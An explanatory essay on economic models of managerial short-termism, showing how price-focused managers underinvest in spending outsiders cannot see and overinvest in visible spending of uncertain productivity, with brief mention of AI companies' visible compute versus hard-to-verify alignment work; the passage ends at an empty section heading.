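# Why short horizons can cause overspending on visible projects and underspending on hidden ones

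## What does a short horizon do to investment that outsiders cannot see?

Managerial short-termism, also called managerial myopia, is the practice of raising a company's current results or share price at the expense of its long-run value. In economic theory, it can lead a company to invest too little or too much, depending on what outsiders can observe, although the usual complaint is only that companies invest too little. If outsiders cannot see how much a company invests, managers who care about today's share price tend to invest too little. If outsiders see the amount but cannot judge how productive the spending is, managers may invest too much, a result that Lucian Bebchuk and Lars Stole derived in 1993. Companies that develop artificial intelligence make both kinds of investment. Listed ones report what they spend on data centres and chips, while outsiders can hardly verify the success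 of alignment work, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend.

The price weight, λ, measures how much a manager cares about today's share price relative to the company's long-run value, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (nothing else matters). First-best investment is the amount that maximises long-run value, and a manager with λ = 0 would choose it. Investing more than that amount is overinvestment, and investing less is underinvestment. If shareholders could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk, first-best investment includes a project that returns 12%, and a manager who turns it down to report a better profit this year underinvests.

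### Why a manager would care about today's price

Pay is the obvious reason for a high λ. Stock awards made up 71.6% of the median pay package for chief executives of S&P 500 companies (the large companies in the main US share index) in 2024, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO Pay Study*. Their effect on λ depends on how much stock vests soon, that is, passes fully into the executive's hands, because an executive who has to hold the shares for ten years has good reason to think about the price in ten years. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2012) uses the amount of stock about to vest to measure short-term concern. When the amount vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and development (R&D) plus net capital expenditure, scaled by total assets, was lower by an annualised 0.2%, or 11% of the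 average investment-to-assets ratio. Boards had granted the stock several years earlier, so the company's current opportunities are unlikely to explain the drop. The investment measure combines R&D with spending on buildings and machines, so it cannot show whether managers cut spending that outsiders could see or spending that they could not.

A takeover threat works in a similar way. Jeremy Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, pointed out that when shareholders are imperfectly informed, temporarily low earnings can leave a company undervalued, and a raider may then buy it for less than it is worth. Managers who want to keep the company, or at least get a fair price for it, have to watch this quarter's profit. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) extended the argument to companies that need to issue new shares, since a lower share price means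 giving up more of the company to raise the same amount of money. He also cited survey evidence, discussed in a 1985 book by James Abegglen and George Stalk, on the objectives of about 500 large US and Japanese companies. US executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives, while Japanese executives ranked it last.

None of this shows that a high λ does harm. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* describes the benchmark case, in which share prices reflect an investment's future gains before the investment pays off. Someone who holds the share for a week then profits from a ten-year project, and managers who maximize today's price make the same decisions as those who maximize long-run value. Michael Jensen, whom Stein quotes, argued in 1986 that myopia arises when managers own too little stock or misunderstand what moves its price. Many economists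 agreed, reasoning that investors will not fall for inflated earnings year after year, so managers who care about the price have no reason to inflate them. Stein accepted that investors would not keep being fooled, but showed that managers may still have a reason to inflate earnings.

### Signalling and signal jamming

His argument depends on a distinction between two ways of influencing what outsiders believe. One is signalling, which means choosing an observable action because outsiders infer a hidden quality from it. For example, when a company publicly borrows heavily to buy back its own shares, investors may conclude that its managers expect enough profit to pay the interest. This inference is sound only if the managers know something that investors do not and weaker companies would find the same move too costly to copy.

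In signal jamming, a company secretly alters a number that outsiders use to judge it, and the outsiders expect this and discount the number. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, applied the idea to an established company that preys on a newcomer. The newcomer does not know how profitable it will be and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market, so the established company interferes with that profit. Everyone already knows the established company's characteristics, so its jamming relies on a hidden action and requires no private knowledge. Stein thought jamming could be worse for society than signalling, because signalling at least gives investors some information, which may help them put their money to better use, whereas jamming has costs and leaves them knowing no more than before.

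### Stein's model: borrowing from next year

In Stein's 1989 model, the jammed number is reported earnings. A company's "natural" earnings are what it would earn if its managers did nothing to manipulate them. They have a lasting part, which carries over from year to year and shifts as good and bad news arrives, and a passing part, which is gone the year after. For example, a new long-term customer adds to the lasting part, while one bad winter at a ski resort lowers only the passing part. Nobody, including managers, sees the two parts separately, so investors must guess from the total how much of any change will last.

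The best guess follows a simple rule:

new forecast = (1 − w) × old forecast + w × this year's natural earnings

The weight is w = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2, where k is the variance of the lasting shocks divided by the variance of the passing ones. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with k. If the passing shocks have twenty times the variance of the lasting ones, k is 0.05 and w is 0.2, so a $10 million surprise moves the forecast for every later year by $2 million.

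In any year, managers can inflate reported earnings by an amount b, for instance by dropping investments whose cost would have counted against profit, but the company loses c(b) the next year. Stein treats this as borrowing from next year's earnings. The first dollar costs 1 + i, where i is the discount rate, the yearly return that shareholders require, because managers first give up the projects that would have earned barely i. Each further dollar means giving up a better project, so the cost of the last dollar, c'(b), rises with b, and long-run value is highest when b is zero.

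Investors cannot observe b, but they can work out how much a manager in this position would borrow. They correct for it by adding c(b) − b to each year's report, and in equilibrium this correction is exactly right.

On the manager's side, Stein assumes that the company pays out all its earnings as a dividend, after which the manager sells a fraction λ of his shares at the market price P and keeps the rest. The manager maximises

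this year's earnings + λP + (1 − λ) × next year's earnings / (1 + i)

Later years drop out, since this year's borrowing has no effect on them. (There is a small inconsistency here, which Stein admits: the manager plans to hold the remaining shares for ever and then sells some more next year. A succession of managers would remove it.)

Now let the manager borrow one more dollar. The dividend goes up by a dollar. Investors, who attribute the extra dollar to natural earnings, raise their forecast for every later year by w, and a perpetual stream of w a year is worth w/i today. The manager gets the fraction λ of that by selling. Against this stands next year's loss of c'(b), discounted by one year, which hurts the manager only through the fraction 1 − λ of shares still in hand. The manager stops borrowing where gain equals loss:

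c'(b) = [(1 + i)/(1 − λ)] × [1 + λw/i]

When λ = 0, the right-hand side is 1 + i, so b is zero and investment is first-best. Any positive λ raises the right-hand side.

Suppose i = 10%, λ = 0.05 and w = 0.2. An extra dollar of reported earnings then raises the value of the shares by 0.2/0.1 = $2. The manager puts a weight of only 5% on today's price because he sells 5% of his shares, so he gains 10 cents from the rise plus the dollar of dividend, or $1.10 in total. The loss he feels is 0.95 × c'(b)/1.10, which equals his gain when c'(b) is about 1.27. Since c'(b) is one plus the return on the last project given up, the manager requires a return of about 27%, when 10% would be enough for the shareholders, and a project that would return 20% never starts.

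The same formula gives the required return for other values, with i at 10% throughout:

| Price weight λ | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.05 | 15.8% | 27.4% | 50.5% |
| 0.10 | 22.2% | 46.7% | 95.6% |
| 0.20 | 37.5% | 92.5% | 202.5% |

The bottom right-hand corner is not a believable description of any company. Stein did not estimate λ or w, and investors in his model judge a company by earnings alone, so a dollar of profit moves the price more than it probably does in reality. The model supports the directions of these effects, but not their sizes.

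Jensen had noted that young biotechnology companies commanded high share prices while investing heavily and losing money. Stein replied that current earnings are a poor guide to such a company's future, so w is low and its managers feel less pressure than those of a mature business. Stein is right that a low w reduces the pressure, but under his own formula it does not remove it. Even in the w = 0 column, the required return exceeds 10%, because the people who buy the manager's shares take over part of next year's loss, and the price they pay cannot reflect borrowing they cannot see.

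### Why managers do it when nobody is fooled

Suppose the cost of each extra dollar borrowed rises evenly from $1.10 to $1.27 over the first $10 million. A company that borrows $10 million every year then gives up about $11.9 million a year to repay the previous round, so its reported earnings end up roughly $1.9 million a year lower than if it had never started. Investors know this, add the $1.9 million back and value the company correctly, so the managers have damaged the company without deceiving anyone.

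But if one manager stops inflating earnings on his own, his company loses $20 million of market value. Investors still expect $10 million of inflation, so when reported earnings come in $10 million short, they conclude that natural earnings have fallen and cut their forecast by $2 million a year. Investors could not solve the problem by assuming that reports were honest, because the first borrowed dollar would then bring the manager $1.10 and cost him 95 cents.

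Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to defect whatever the other does. Cooperation here would mean that managers don't inflate earnings and investors don't discount them, but it collapses because managers would exploit it. The comparison fits managers closely because the condition for b does not depend on what investors expect, so the best amount to borrow is the same whether investors are trusting or suspicious. It fits investors less well, since they have no temptation to cheat and are only trying to forecast accurately.

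Economists applied this logic to employees' effort before they applied it to investment. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which first appeared in 1982, Holmstrom (1999) described employees whose ability the labour market infers from their output. They work harder to look more able, but employers expect the extra effort and allow for it. The employees still have to keep it up, because anyone who slackens looks less able than he is. This trap can do some good, because the employees are paid in advance and would otherwise have no reason to work. Stein's managers, by contrast, sacrifice good projects and produce nothing in return.

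That contrast also shows a weakness in Stein's model, in which a manager with λ = 0 invests perfectly because no managers are lazy or empire-building. Jensen argued that such managers exist and that pressure from the stock market disciplines them. Stein granted that both sides have arguments and that the facts often fit either. For example, companies tend to cut both costs and investment after leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money. Jensen's followers could argue that these cuts eliminate waste, and Stein could reply that they probably eliminate some good projects too, especially those whose costs are recorded as operating expenses.

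Executives admit to much of this behaviour. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed more than 400 of them, and 78% said they sacrifice long-term value to smooth earnings. In the same survey, 55% said they would delay starting a project to avoid missing an earnings target, as Duke's Fuqua School of Business reported in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*. These answers show that the temptation is common, but not how much value companies lose by giving in to it. The evidence on that is thinner, and Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, call the debate unsettled.

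They also dispute that investors learn nothing from cuts in investment. In their model, the manager knows whether a fall in the share price reflects passing bad luck or lasting damage. Cutting investment to report higher earnings is too expensive for a damaged company, so a healthy one can do it to signal its health. They tested this using a 2003 scandal in which US regulators investigated mutual funds for illegal trading. Savers withdrew their money, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had done nothing wrong. A one-standard-deviation increase in ownership by the tainted funds was associated with a 16.4 percentage point higher likelihood that a company met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts by cutting R&D, against an average of 11.2%. Among the more exposed companies, those that did so also had better share returns when they announced their earnings, which would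 be surprising if investors disregarded earnings raised this way. Their shares went on to outperform those of matched companies over the next three years. This last finding fits the signalling explanation slightly less well, because investors who understood the signal would have raised the price at once. Even on this account, healthy companies invest less than they would if they had no need to signal.

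### The investment has to be hidden

Stein's result depends on investors being unable to observe b. He called this assumption crucial and gave examples of where it holds. A company that assigns more staff to looking after its clients is investing in their loyalty, but the expense looks like any other operating expense. A company whose customers find it troublesome to switch suppliers can invest in market share by charging low prices for a while, but outsiders see a thin profit margin. If such a company is myopic, it charges too much. R&D fits the assumption less clearly, because accounting conventions separate it from other expenses and investors can see when a company cuts it. R&D is popular with researchers, but this visibility makes it a doubtful test of a theory about hidden investment.

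Stein's one case study is of Analog Devices, a US semiconductor manufacturer. In 1980 it set up a subsidiary to finance small technology companies, and by the end of 1984 it had put over $28 million into more than a dozen of them. Analog carried these stakes at cost, so the small companies' losses did not reduce its reported profit. In 1985 a new accounting standard required Analog to deduct the losses, and over the next three years the deductions averaged 18% of profits. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987. Stein found this suggestive, and it is, but the evidence is mixed. Analog reported the venture losses separately, so investors could have allowed for them, and its in-house R&D kept growing as a share of sales even though that also reduced profit.

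By contrast, outsiders can easily see how much a company spends on a new factory, so a manager who cancels one cannot pass off the saving as better business. Stein concluded that expenditures on plant and equipment are "least likely to be sacrificed in the quest for higher stock prices". This makes his theory hard to test, because the spending it exempts is the kind that company accounts record most accurately. Investors in the model draw no conclusions from the size of a factory budget, so the model cannot show whether a manager with a high λ keeps visible spending at the first-best amount or raises it further.

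## When does a short horizon lead to too much investment?

A manager can't pass off a cancelled factory as better business if investors can see the cancellation, but may still gain by building a factory that is too large. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, studied managers who know more than investors do about their company's long-run projects. According to the working-paper version, *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects* (1994), these managers care about both the short-term and long-term share price. Bebchuk and Stole found underinvestment when investors can't see the amount invested, as earlier research had predicted, and overinvestment when investors can see the amount but not the return on each unit invested, which the manager knows.

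In *Module 5*, a set of accounting lecture slides, Jiang (2025) treats this pairing as a rule of thumb and adds that whether a short horizon leads to too much or too little investment depends on the setting.

In *Imprecision in Accounting Measurement*, Kanodia, Singh and Spero (2005) present a model that produces both overspending and underspending. They built it to study whether companies should measure their investments precisely, but this section needs only its two simplest cases. In *How Much Value Does Accounting Imprecision Enhance?*, Liang (2019) gives a version that takes a few lines of algebra.

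### A project that pays now and later

In Liang's version, a shareholder owns a company for one period and then sells it. The manager, who acts for this shareholder, chooses the size k of a project. Before the sale, the project earns

θk − ck²/2

and after the sale it earns a further γθk, which goes to the buyer. The number γ measures how large the later return is compared with the immediate one. The term ck²/2 is the cost of the project, and it grows faster than the project does, so each further unit costs more than the last.

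Suppose k is the number of production lines, money is in millions of dollars, and θ = 10, γ = 1 and c = 2. Each line then brings in $10 million before the sale and $10 million after it, and k lines cost k² million dollars. The tenth line costs $19 million and brings in $20 million in total, so it is worth building. The eleventh would cost $21 million, more than it would bring in. The first-best investment is therefore ten lines, which cost $100 million and bring in $200 million, for a net value of $100 million.

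In general, long-run value is (1 + γ)θk − ck²/2, and it is highest when the cost of a little more investment, ck, equals the full return on it, (1 + γ)θ. First-best investment is therefore

k = [(1 + γ)/c] × θ

If investors know both k and θ, the company invests this amount even when the manager cares only about the share price. They pay γθk for the company, which is what the project will earn after the sale, so the manager gets full credit for every line he builds. Jiang (2023), in *BA 932 Session 8 Real Effects of Accounting Disclosure*, shows this for a class of models. A distortion requires a positive λ and something that the manager knows but cannot credibly tell the market.

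### When investors cannot see the amount

Now suppose investors know θ but not k. Any investment figure the company publishes contains some measurement error. Because investors know θ, they can work out how much a manager in this position would invest, and they price the company on that basis. They attribute any difference between the published figure and that amount to measurement error and ignore it.

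The price then does not respond to what the manager actually does. If he cares only about the price and this period's profit (λ = 1), the later return on an extra line is worth nothing to him, and he invests until the cost of a little more equals the immediate return alone:

k = θ/c

In the example, he builds five lines because the sixth would cost $11 million and bring in only $10 million before the sale. The project earns $50 million − $25 million = $25 million in the first period, and the buyer pays $50 million for the later return. Its total value is therefore $75 million, a quarter less than at first best.

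Investors cannot prevent this by paying more for the company. If they paid $100 million in the belief that it had ten lines, the manager would still build five, because five is the most profitable number at any fixed price. If he built ten while investors expected five, his shareholder would break even in the first period and sell for $50 million, ending up $25 million worse off than if he had built five. As in Stein's model, the damage occurs even though investors correctly anticipate what the manager will do.

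It is hard to believe that the argument holds for any measurement error, however small. A company with perfectly accurate accounts would build ten lines, while one whose accounts were off by a few dollars would build five. Investors in this case are certain of θ, and hence of k, so no evidence changes their belief about k. Real investors are never so sure of a company's prospects. The case best describes an investment that the accounts do not show at all, like the client service and low prices in Stein's examples.

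### When investors see the amount but not the productivity

If investors see k exactly but not θ, they judge the project's quality by the number of lines, because they know that a better project justifies a larger investment. Investment is therefore a signal, even though, as Liang notes, the company need not intend to communicate anything.

A simple way to solve the problem, which Jiang calls guess-and-verify, is to assume a rule that investors might believe and then look for the version of the rule that managers would really follow. Suppose investors believe that companies invest in proportion to productivity, k = bθ, for some number b. When they see k, they infer a productivity of k/b, and they pay

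P = γ × k × (k/b) = γk²/b

A manager with λ = 1 chooses k to maximise this period's profit plus the price:

θk − ck²/2 + γk²/b

He stops where a little more investment adds nothing, which gives θ − ck + 2γk/b = 0. If investors are right about the rule, k equals bθ. Putting this in gives θ − cbθ + 2γθ = 0, so b = (1 + 2γ)/c and

k = [(1 + 2γ)/c] × θ

The overinvestment comes from the 2, which appears because k enters the price twice, once as the number of lines and once as evidence of what each line will earn.

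In the example, b is 1.5 and the company builds 15 lines. At that point, the price rises at a rate of $20 million per additional line. Half of this is the later return the line will actually bring. The other half arises because investors raise their estimate of θ by two thirds and apply the increase to all 15 lines. The manager therefore sees a return of $30 million on a line ($10 million from immediate profit and $20 million from the price), when the true return is $20 million. He keeps building until a line costs $30 million.

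Fifteen lines cost $225 million. They bring in $150 million before the sale, so the company loses $75 million in the first period, and the buyer pays $150 million for the rest. The net gain is $75 million, the same as in the hidden case. All of the damage comes from the last five lines, which cost $125 million and return $100 million. The project still returns a third more than it cost, so an outsider who checked only whether it made money would find nothing wrong.

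### Managers who care about both

Few managers care only about today's price. To allow for the others, let the manager maximise

this period's profit + λP + (1 − λ) × γθk

which is the form that Stein used. When investors cannot see k, the price is fixed as before, so the manager counts only the fraction 1 − λ of the later return. He stops where ck = θ + (1 − λ)γθ. When they see k but not θ, the price is again γk²/b, and he stops where ck = θ + (1 − λ)γθ + 2λγk/b. Setting k = bθ gives the second of these formulas:

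hidden amount: k = [(1 + γ − λγ)/c] × θ

visible amount, unknown productivity: k = [(1 + γ + λγ)/c] × θ

With λ = 0, investment equals the first-best amount in both cases. As λ rises, hidden investment falls below that amount and visible investment rises above it at the same rate. When investment is hidden, the manager gets λγθ too little credit for the later return on each line. When it is visible, the manager gets full credit for the line, plus an extra λγθ because investors think better of the other lines.

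With the numbers used above, the results are:

| Price weight λ | Lines built when the amount is hidden | Lines built when it is visible and productivity is unknown | Value of the project in either case ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 8.75 | 11.25 | 98.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 93.75 |
| 0.75 | 6.25 | 13.75 | 85.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 75 |

The loss is the fraction [λγ/(1 + γ)]² of the first-best value. Because λ is squared, a mild concern for the share price does little harm. At λ = 0.05, the company builds a quarter of a line too many or too few and loses about 0.06% of the project's value. In Stein's model, the same λ could raise the return that a manager requires from 10% to 27%. The results differ because Stein's investors apply a change in this year's earnings to every later year, while Liang's draw a conclusion about a single project. Neither model is a guide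 to the size of the effect in an actual company. The exact symmetry between the two columns comes from the assumptions that returns are proportional to investment and that costs rise with the square of investment.

The loss formula also shows which projects are most at risk. When γ is small, most of the return arrives before the sale, and the price hardly matters. When γ is large, the company spends mainly for the future, and a manager with λ = 1 invests up to twice the first-best amount. Underinvestment is also worst in these projects if their cost is hidden.

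Publishing the amount invested therefore does not fix the problem by itself. In the λ = 1 row, a company that starts to disclose its spending exactly goes from five lines too few to five too many, and the project is worth $75 million either way. Investment would return to the first-best level if θ were known as well.

### Why less productive companies do not imitate

When investment is visible, the result is a separating equilibrium, in which companies of different productivity invest different amounts and outsiders correctly infer productivity from their investment. It is not obvious that this can last, because a company with a worse project could build as many lines as a better one and sell for the same price.

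With λ still at 1, a company with θ = 8 builds 12 lines under the rule and sells for $96 million. If it built 15, investors would think its θ was 10 and pay $150 million, which is $54 million more. The three extra lines would cost $81 million and bring in $8 million each before the sale, for a net cost of $57 million. Imitating a company with θ = 10 would therefore leave its shareholder $3 million worse off.

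The company with θ = 10 faces the same prices, but its three extra lines bring in $30 million before the sale. Going from 12 to 15 lines costs it $51 million net and raises its price by $54 million, so it gains $3 million, while its rival would lose $3 million by doing the same. Investors can rely on the signal because the better company recovers more of its spending before the sale.

Investors could not tell the two companies apart in this way if they expected every company to invest the first-best amount, which in this example is one line per unit of productivity. They would take a company with ten lines to have θ = 10 and pay $100 million for it. The company with θ = 8 ought to build eight lines, which would make its project worth $64 million. If it built ten, it would lose $20 million in the first period, sell for $100 million and come out with $80 million. It would gain even more by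 building 20, because in this example each extra line raises the price by exactly what it costs and also brings in $8 million. Investors would soon notice that companies with many lines were earning less than expected, and would pay less for a given number of lines. At 1.5 lines per unit of productivity, managers build exactly as many lines as investors expect.

The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on education as a signal of ability, in which able workers study more than they otherwise would so that employers can distinguish them from less able ones. Jiang gives a simpler example with investment. A company is worth r + K, where K is its visible investment and r is a hidden quality, and investing costs K²/(2r), which is lower for better companies. First-best investment is r, but a manager who cares about the price invests about 1.62r. This difference in cost leads to overinvestment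 even though a unit of investment adds the same amount to every company's value.

If the project in the main example earned nothing before the sale, a manager with λ = 1 would care only about its cost and the price. Both are the same for a good project and a bad one, so the bad company could copy the good one at no disadvantage, and investors would learn nothing from the amount invested. If λ is below 1, the good company can still separate itself from the bad one, because its manager gets part of the later return himself. It then invests (1 + λ) times the first-best amount. At λ = 0.9 it would build 9.5 lines when five is best, and the project would lose 81% of its value. In a related model by Kanodia and Lee, which Jiang works through, owners sell the whole company, and their investment is credible only because a report on the project's performance comes out before the sale.

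Whether companies overinvest also depends on which action is easier for the better company. In the model by Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, the signal is a cut in investment that only a healthy company can withstand, so the result is underinvestment, even though investors may see the cut. High productivity has the opposite effect because it makes spending more attractive. Overinvestment therefore depends on investors reading high spending as good news, and they have reason to do so only where companies with better prospects find it easier to spend.

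### Why the waste persists, and who pays for it

In the separating equilibrium, investors infer θ correctly for every company and pay exactly what the later returns are worth, so a company could spend far too much even though its shares were priced correctly. This differs from a bubble, in which investors expect too much from the spending.

Investors' accuracy does not prevent overspending, because they infer productivity from the overspending. If the company with θ = 10 builds the ten lines that would maximise its long-run value, investors who expect 1.5 lines per unit of productivity conclude that θ is only 6.67. They pay $66.7 million for a project that will earn $100 million after the sale. The company breaks even before the sale, so its shareholder ends up with $66.7 million, compared with $75 million if it had overspent like everyone else. In slides also titled *Imprecision in Accounting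 Measurement*, Gee describes companies as caught up in the possibility of deception. Investors allow for overspending, so a company that stops on its own looks less productive than it is.

The manager could announce that θ is 10 and that ten lines are enough, but a manager with θ = 8 would say the same, since the announcement costs nothing. Investing in 15 lines is more convincing because it would cost the manager with θ = 8 more than the manager with θ = 10.

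The shareholder who owns the company when it overinvests bears the whole cost. He loses $75 million in the first period and sells for $150 million, which leaves him with $75 million instead of the $100 million he would have had with first-best investment. The buyer pays $150 million and later receives $150 million, so he loses nothing on the purchase. But he is then the current shareholder when his manager chooses a new project. In Liang's version, one owner follows another indefinitely, and each pays a fair price for the company and bears the waste of one project before he sells.

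Given what investors believe, the manager serves the shareholder he works for best by choosing 15 lines, and a shareholder who chose k himself would choose the same number. Kanodia and colleagues deliberately leave out any conflict between managers and owners. So paying managers in shares would not solve the problem if the shareholders themselves intend to sell before the later return arrives. The shareholders would have to hold for longer or find another way to convince buyers.

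Liang assumes that the current shareholder receives the first period's profit privately, which is somewhat doubtful. If investors could see that profit exactly, they would not need the signal. From 15 lines and a loss of $75 million, they could work out that the lines had brought in $150 million, or $10 million each, and the reason to overspend would disappear. Listed companies do publish their profits, but these figures usually combine a single project's results with those of the rest of the company, and luck also affects them. Investors therefore learn something about θ from profits, but not everything. The model leaves out this partial information, so it probably exaggerates the distortion.

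The other assumption is that companies end up in a separating equilibrium. Jiang says that he focuses on these equilibria, but signalling models often have others. For instance, companies of somewhat different productivity may all invest the same amount if investors would treat any other amount as a bad sign. Investors then learn less, and some of the companies may invest too little. The algebra shows that overinvestment is a stable outcome but does not rule out the others, though economists have good reasons to think overinvestment is the most natural one.

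### The least productive company

The formula for visible investment applies without correction only if productivity can fall to zero or has no minimum, as in Liang's version, where productivity follows a bell curve. If the minimum productivity is known to be positive, a company at that minimum has no reason to overspend.

Suppose the minimum θ is 5, again with γ = 1, c = 2 and λ = 1. Under the formula, the company with that θ would build 7.5 lines, and its project would be worth $18.75 million. Its first-best investment is five lines, which would make the project worth $25 million. The company would cut back to five, because investors already think it is the least productive company there is and could not think any worse of it. Gee attributes the condition that the worst company invests the first-best amount to work by John Riley in 1979.

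The change affects every other company too, since each has to invest enough to distinguish itself from those just below it. Let k'(θ) be the rate at which investment rises with productivity. Managers' choices and investors' inferences fit together only if

k'(θ) × [ck − (1 + γ)θ] = γk

The bracket is the cost of a little more investment minus its full return. Investment rises with productivity, so k'(θ) is positive, and so is the right-hand side. The bracket must then be positive, so a company above the minimum spends more on its last unit of investment than it will ever get back. Kanodia and colleagues derive the same condition for more general costs and returns, so the direction of the result does not depend on the example's formulas.

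The solution of the equation is

θ = ck/(1 + 2γ) + A × k^(−(1 + γ)/γ)

With A = 0, this is the earlier formula turned round. Otherwise, the least productive company fixes A, because the solution has to pass through its first-best investment. In the example the equation becomes θ = 2k/3 + A/k², and since θ = 5 has to go with k = 5, A is about 41.7. The amounts are then:

| Productivity θ | First-best lines | Lines built when the minimum θ is 5 | Lines built when the minimum θ is zero | Value lost when the minimum θ is 5 ($ million) |
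|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 22.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 98.6 |

The exemption is narrow, since a company with θ = 5.1 already builds about 5.8 lines, and by θ = 10 the minimum makes hardly any difference. The loss grows quickly with productivity, so it is largest for the companies whose investments are most worth making. It grows because a more productive company has more inferior ones to distinguish itself from and a larger project to inflate.

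## What happens when one company makes both visible and hidden investments?

Suppose the company with the production lines also runs a training programme for its sales staff. Investors can count the lines but don't know how productive they are. They know what a training course is worth but can't see what the company spends on training, because the cost is included in the wage bill. If a course has the same costs and returns as a line, and the manager cares only about this period's profit and the share price (λ = 1), the single-project formulas apply to each project separately. He builds 15 lines and runs five courses, when ten of each would be best, so he spends $225 million on lines and $25 million on training instead of $100 million on each.

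The money for the extra lines did not come from training. The manager's high λ causes both the overspending on lines and the underspending on training, and neither causes the other. If investors learned the lines' true productivity, he would cut back to ten lines and save $125 million, but he would still run only five courses because investors would still not see a sixth.

### What crowding out requires

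Crowding out means that a rise in one kind of spending causes a fall in another. When neither project affects what the other earns, this can happen only if the two draw on something limited, such as money, staff or time. Suppose the company can raise no more than $240 million. That would cover the first-best amount of both projects with $40 million to spare. But a manager who pays for his 15 lines first has $15 million left, which buys fewer than four courses. The drop from ten courses to five occurs because investors can't see training. Only the further drop from five to fewer than four is crowding out. (A real manager would probably trim both projects a little, which makes the effect on training smaller.)

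A company that wants to spend more on machines can often find the money by borrowing, issuing shares, cutting its dividend or drawing on its cash. A bigger factory makes training more expensive to fund if lenders charge more as the company's debts grow, but not if it can raise any amount at the same rate. Experienced staff, managers' attention and, at an AI company, chips are harder to obtain at short notice than money, so visible projects are more likely to crowd out hidden ones by using up these resources than by using up the budget.

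In a company that spends heavily on what outsiders see and little on what they don't, the visible spending may not be crowding out the hidden spending. To show crowding out, a researcher would have to find a case where visible spending rose for a reason unrelated to hidden spending and check whether hidden spending then fell.

### One visible and one hidden input

Separate projects are a convenient fiction, since a new machine is worth more to a company whose staff know how to use it. Kanodia, Sapra and Venugopalan (2004), in *Should Intangibles Be Measured*, studied a company whose investments depend on each other in this way. It chooses a visible investment K, such as machinery, and a hidden investment N, such as research or training, which its accounts mix with operating costs. Together they produce an expected profit, before the cost of investing, of

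Q = θ × K^a × N^h

in each of two years. The exponents show how strongly profit responds: 1% more K raises it by a%, and 1% more N raises it by h%. Their sum is below one, so doubling both investments less than doubles profit. Investors know θ here, which removes the reason for overinvestment in the previous section.

The manager maximises the company's cash at the end of the first year plus what investors will then pay for the second year's profit, so λ = 1. Kanodia (2006) defends this emphasis on price in *Accounting Disclosure and Real Effects*, pointing out that companies almost never wind up and pay out what they are worth. Shareholders get their money by selling shares, so a company has to consider how the market will price its decisions.

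An extra dollar of K adds aQ/K to each year's profit, and an extra dollar of N adds hQ/N. At first best, the last dollar of each earns back a dollar over the two years, so 2aQ/K = 1 and 2hQ/N = 1. Together, these conditions give K/N = a/h. If a and h are equal, the company should spend the same on both.

When N is hidden, investors see only K and reported income, which is the year's profit minus the spending on N. An extra dollar of N changes reported income by hQ/N − 1. As in Stein's model, investors move their forecast by a fraction w of any surprise in income, so the manager's total gain is (1 + w) × (hQ/N − 1). He stops where this is zero:

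N = hQ

The weight w drops out. First-best N is 2hQ, so at any given level of profit the company makes half the hidden investment it should. The manager leaves the second year's return on N out of the calculation, as with hidden production lines.

Investors can work this out for themselves. Substituting the formula for Q gives N = (hθK^a)^(1/(1−h)), so they can infer N from K, and when K rises by 1% their guess rises by a/(1 − h)%. An extra dollar of K is therefore worth three things to the manager. It adds aQ/K to this year's profit and aQ/K to investors' forecast of next year's. It also leads them to believe that N has risen by [a/(1 − h)] × N/K dollars, and each of those dollars adds a dollar to the forecast, because the last dollar of N earns exactly a dollar a year. The manager stops where

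2aQ/K + [a/(1 − h)] × N/K = 1

Since Q = N/h, this becomes

K/N = 2a/h + a/(1 − h) = (a/h) × [1 + 1/(1 − h)]

The term in square brackets is always greater than two, so the ratio of visible to hidden investment is more than double its first-best level.

With a = h = 0.3, the ratio of K to N is 2.43 times its first-best level. K is about 84% of its first-best level and N about 34%, so the company spends too little on both, but the shortfall is larger for the hidden investment. K is low because machines earn less when few people have been trained to run them. Jiang, in *Real effects of accounting disclosures*, calls the result "relative overinvestment in tangibles". The word "relative" matters because someone who looked only at the ratio would wrongly conclude that the company had bought too many machines.

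Forcing the company to make fewer visible investments would not help. Investors correctly infer its hidden investment, so the share price reflects the full effect of any change in visible investment, including how hidden investment responds. The manager therefore already chooses the level of visible investment that maximises long-run value, given that response. If a regulator forced him to cut visible investment by a fifth, he would cut hidden investment by a further 9%, and the company would be worth slightly less.

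Jiang says that K has a signalling role here, but the term is slightly loose because everyone already knows the company's productivity and investors are inferring a hidden action. Jiang's other term, "bonding equilibrium", fits better and comes from work by Grossman and Hart in 1982. Buying machines commits the company to some training, because the machines make that training worthwhile. The investors' inference brings both investments closer to first best. If investors ignored K when they guessed N, K would fall from 84% of first best to 59% and N from 34% to 30%.

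A lower λ reduces the tilt. If this year's income told investors nothing about next year's (w = 0), the same steps would give

K/N = (a/h) × [2 + λh/(1 − h)]/(2 − λ)

When a manager is moderately concerned with the share price (λ = 0.5), visible investment K is 96% of its first-best level, but hidden investment N is only 65%. The ratio of K to N is therefore 1.48 times its first-best value.

### Why hidden spending stays hidden

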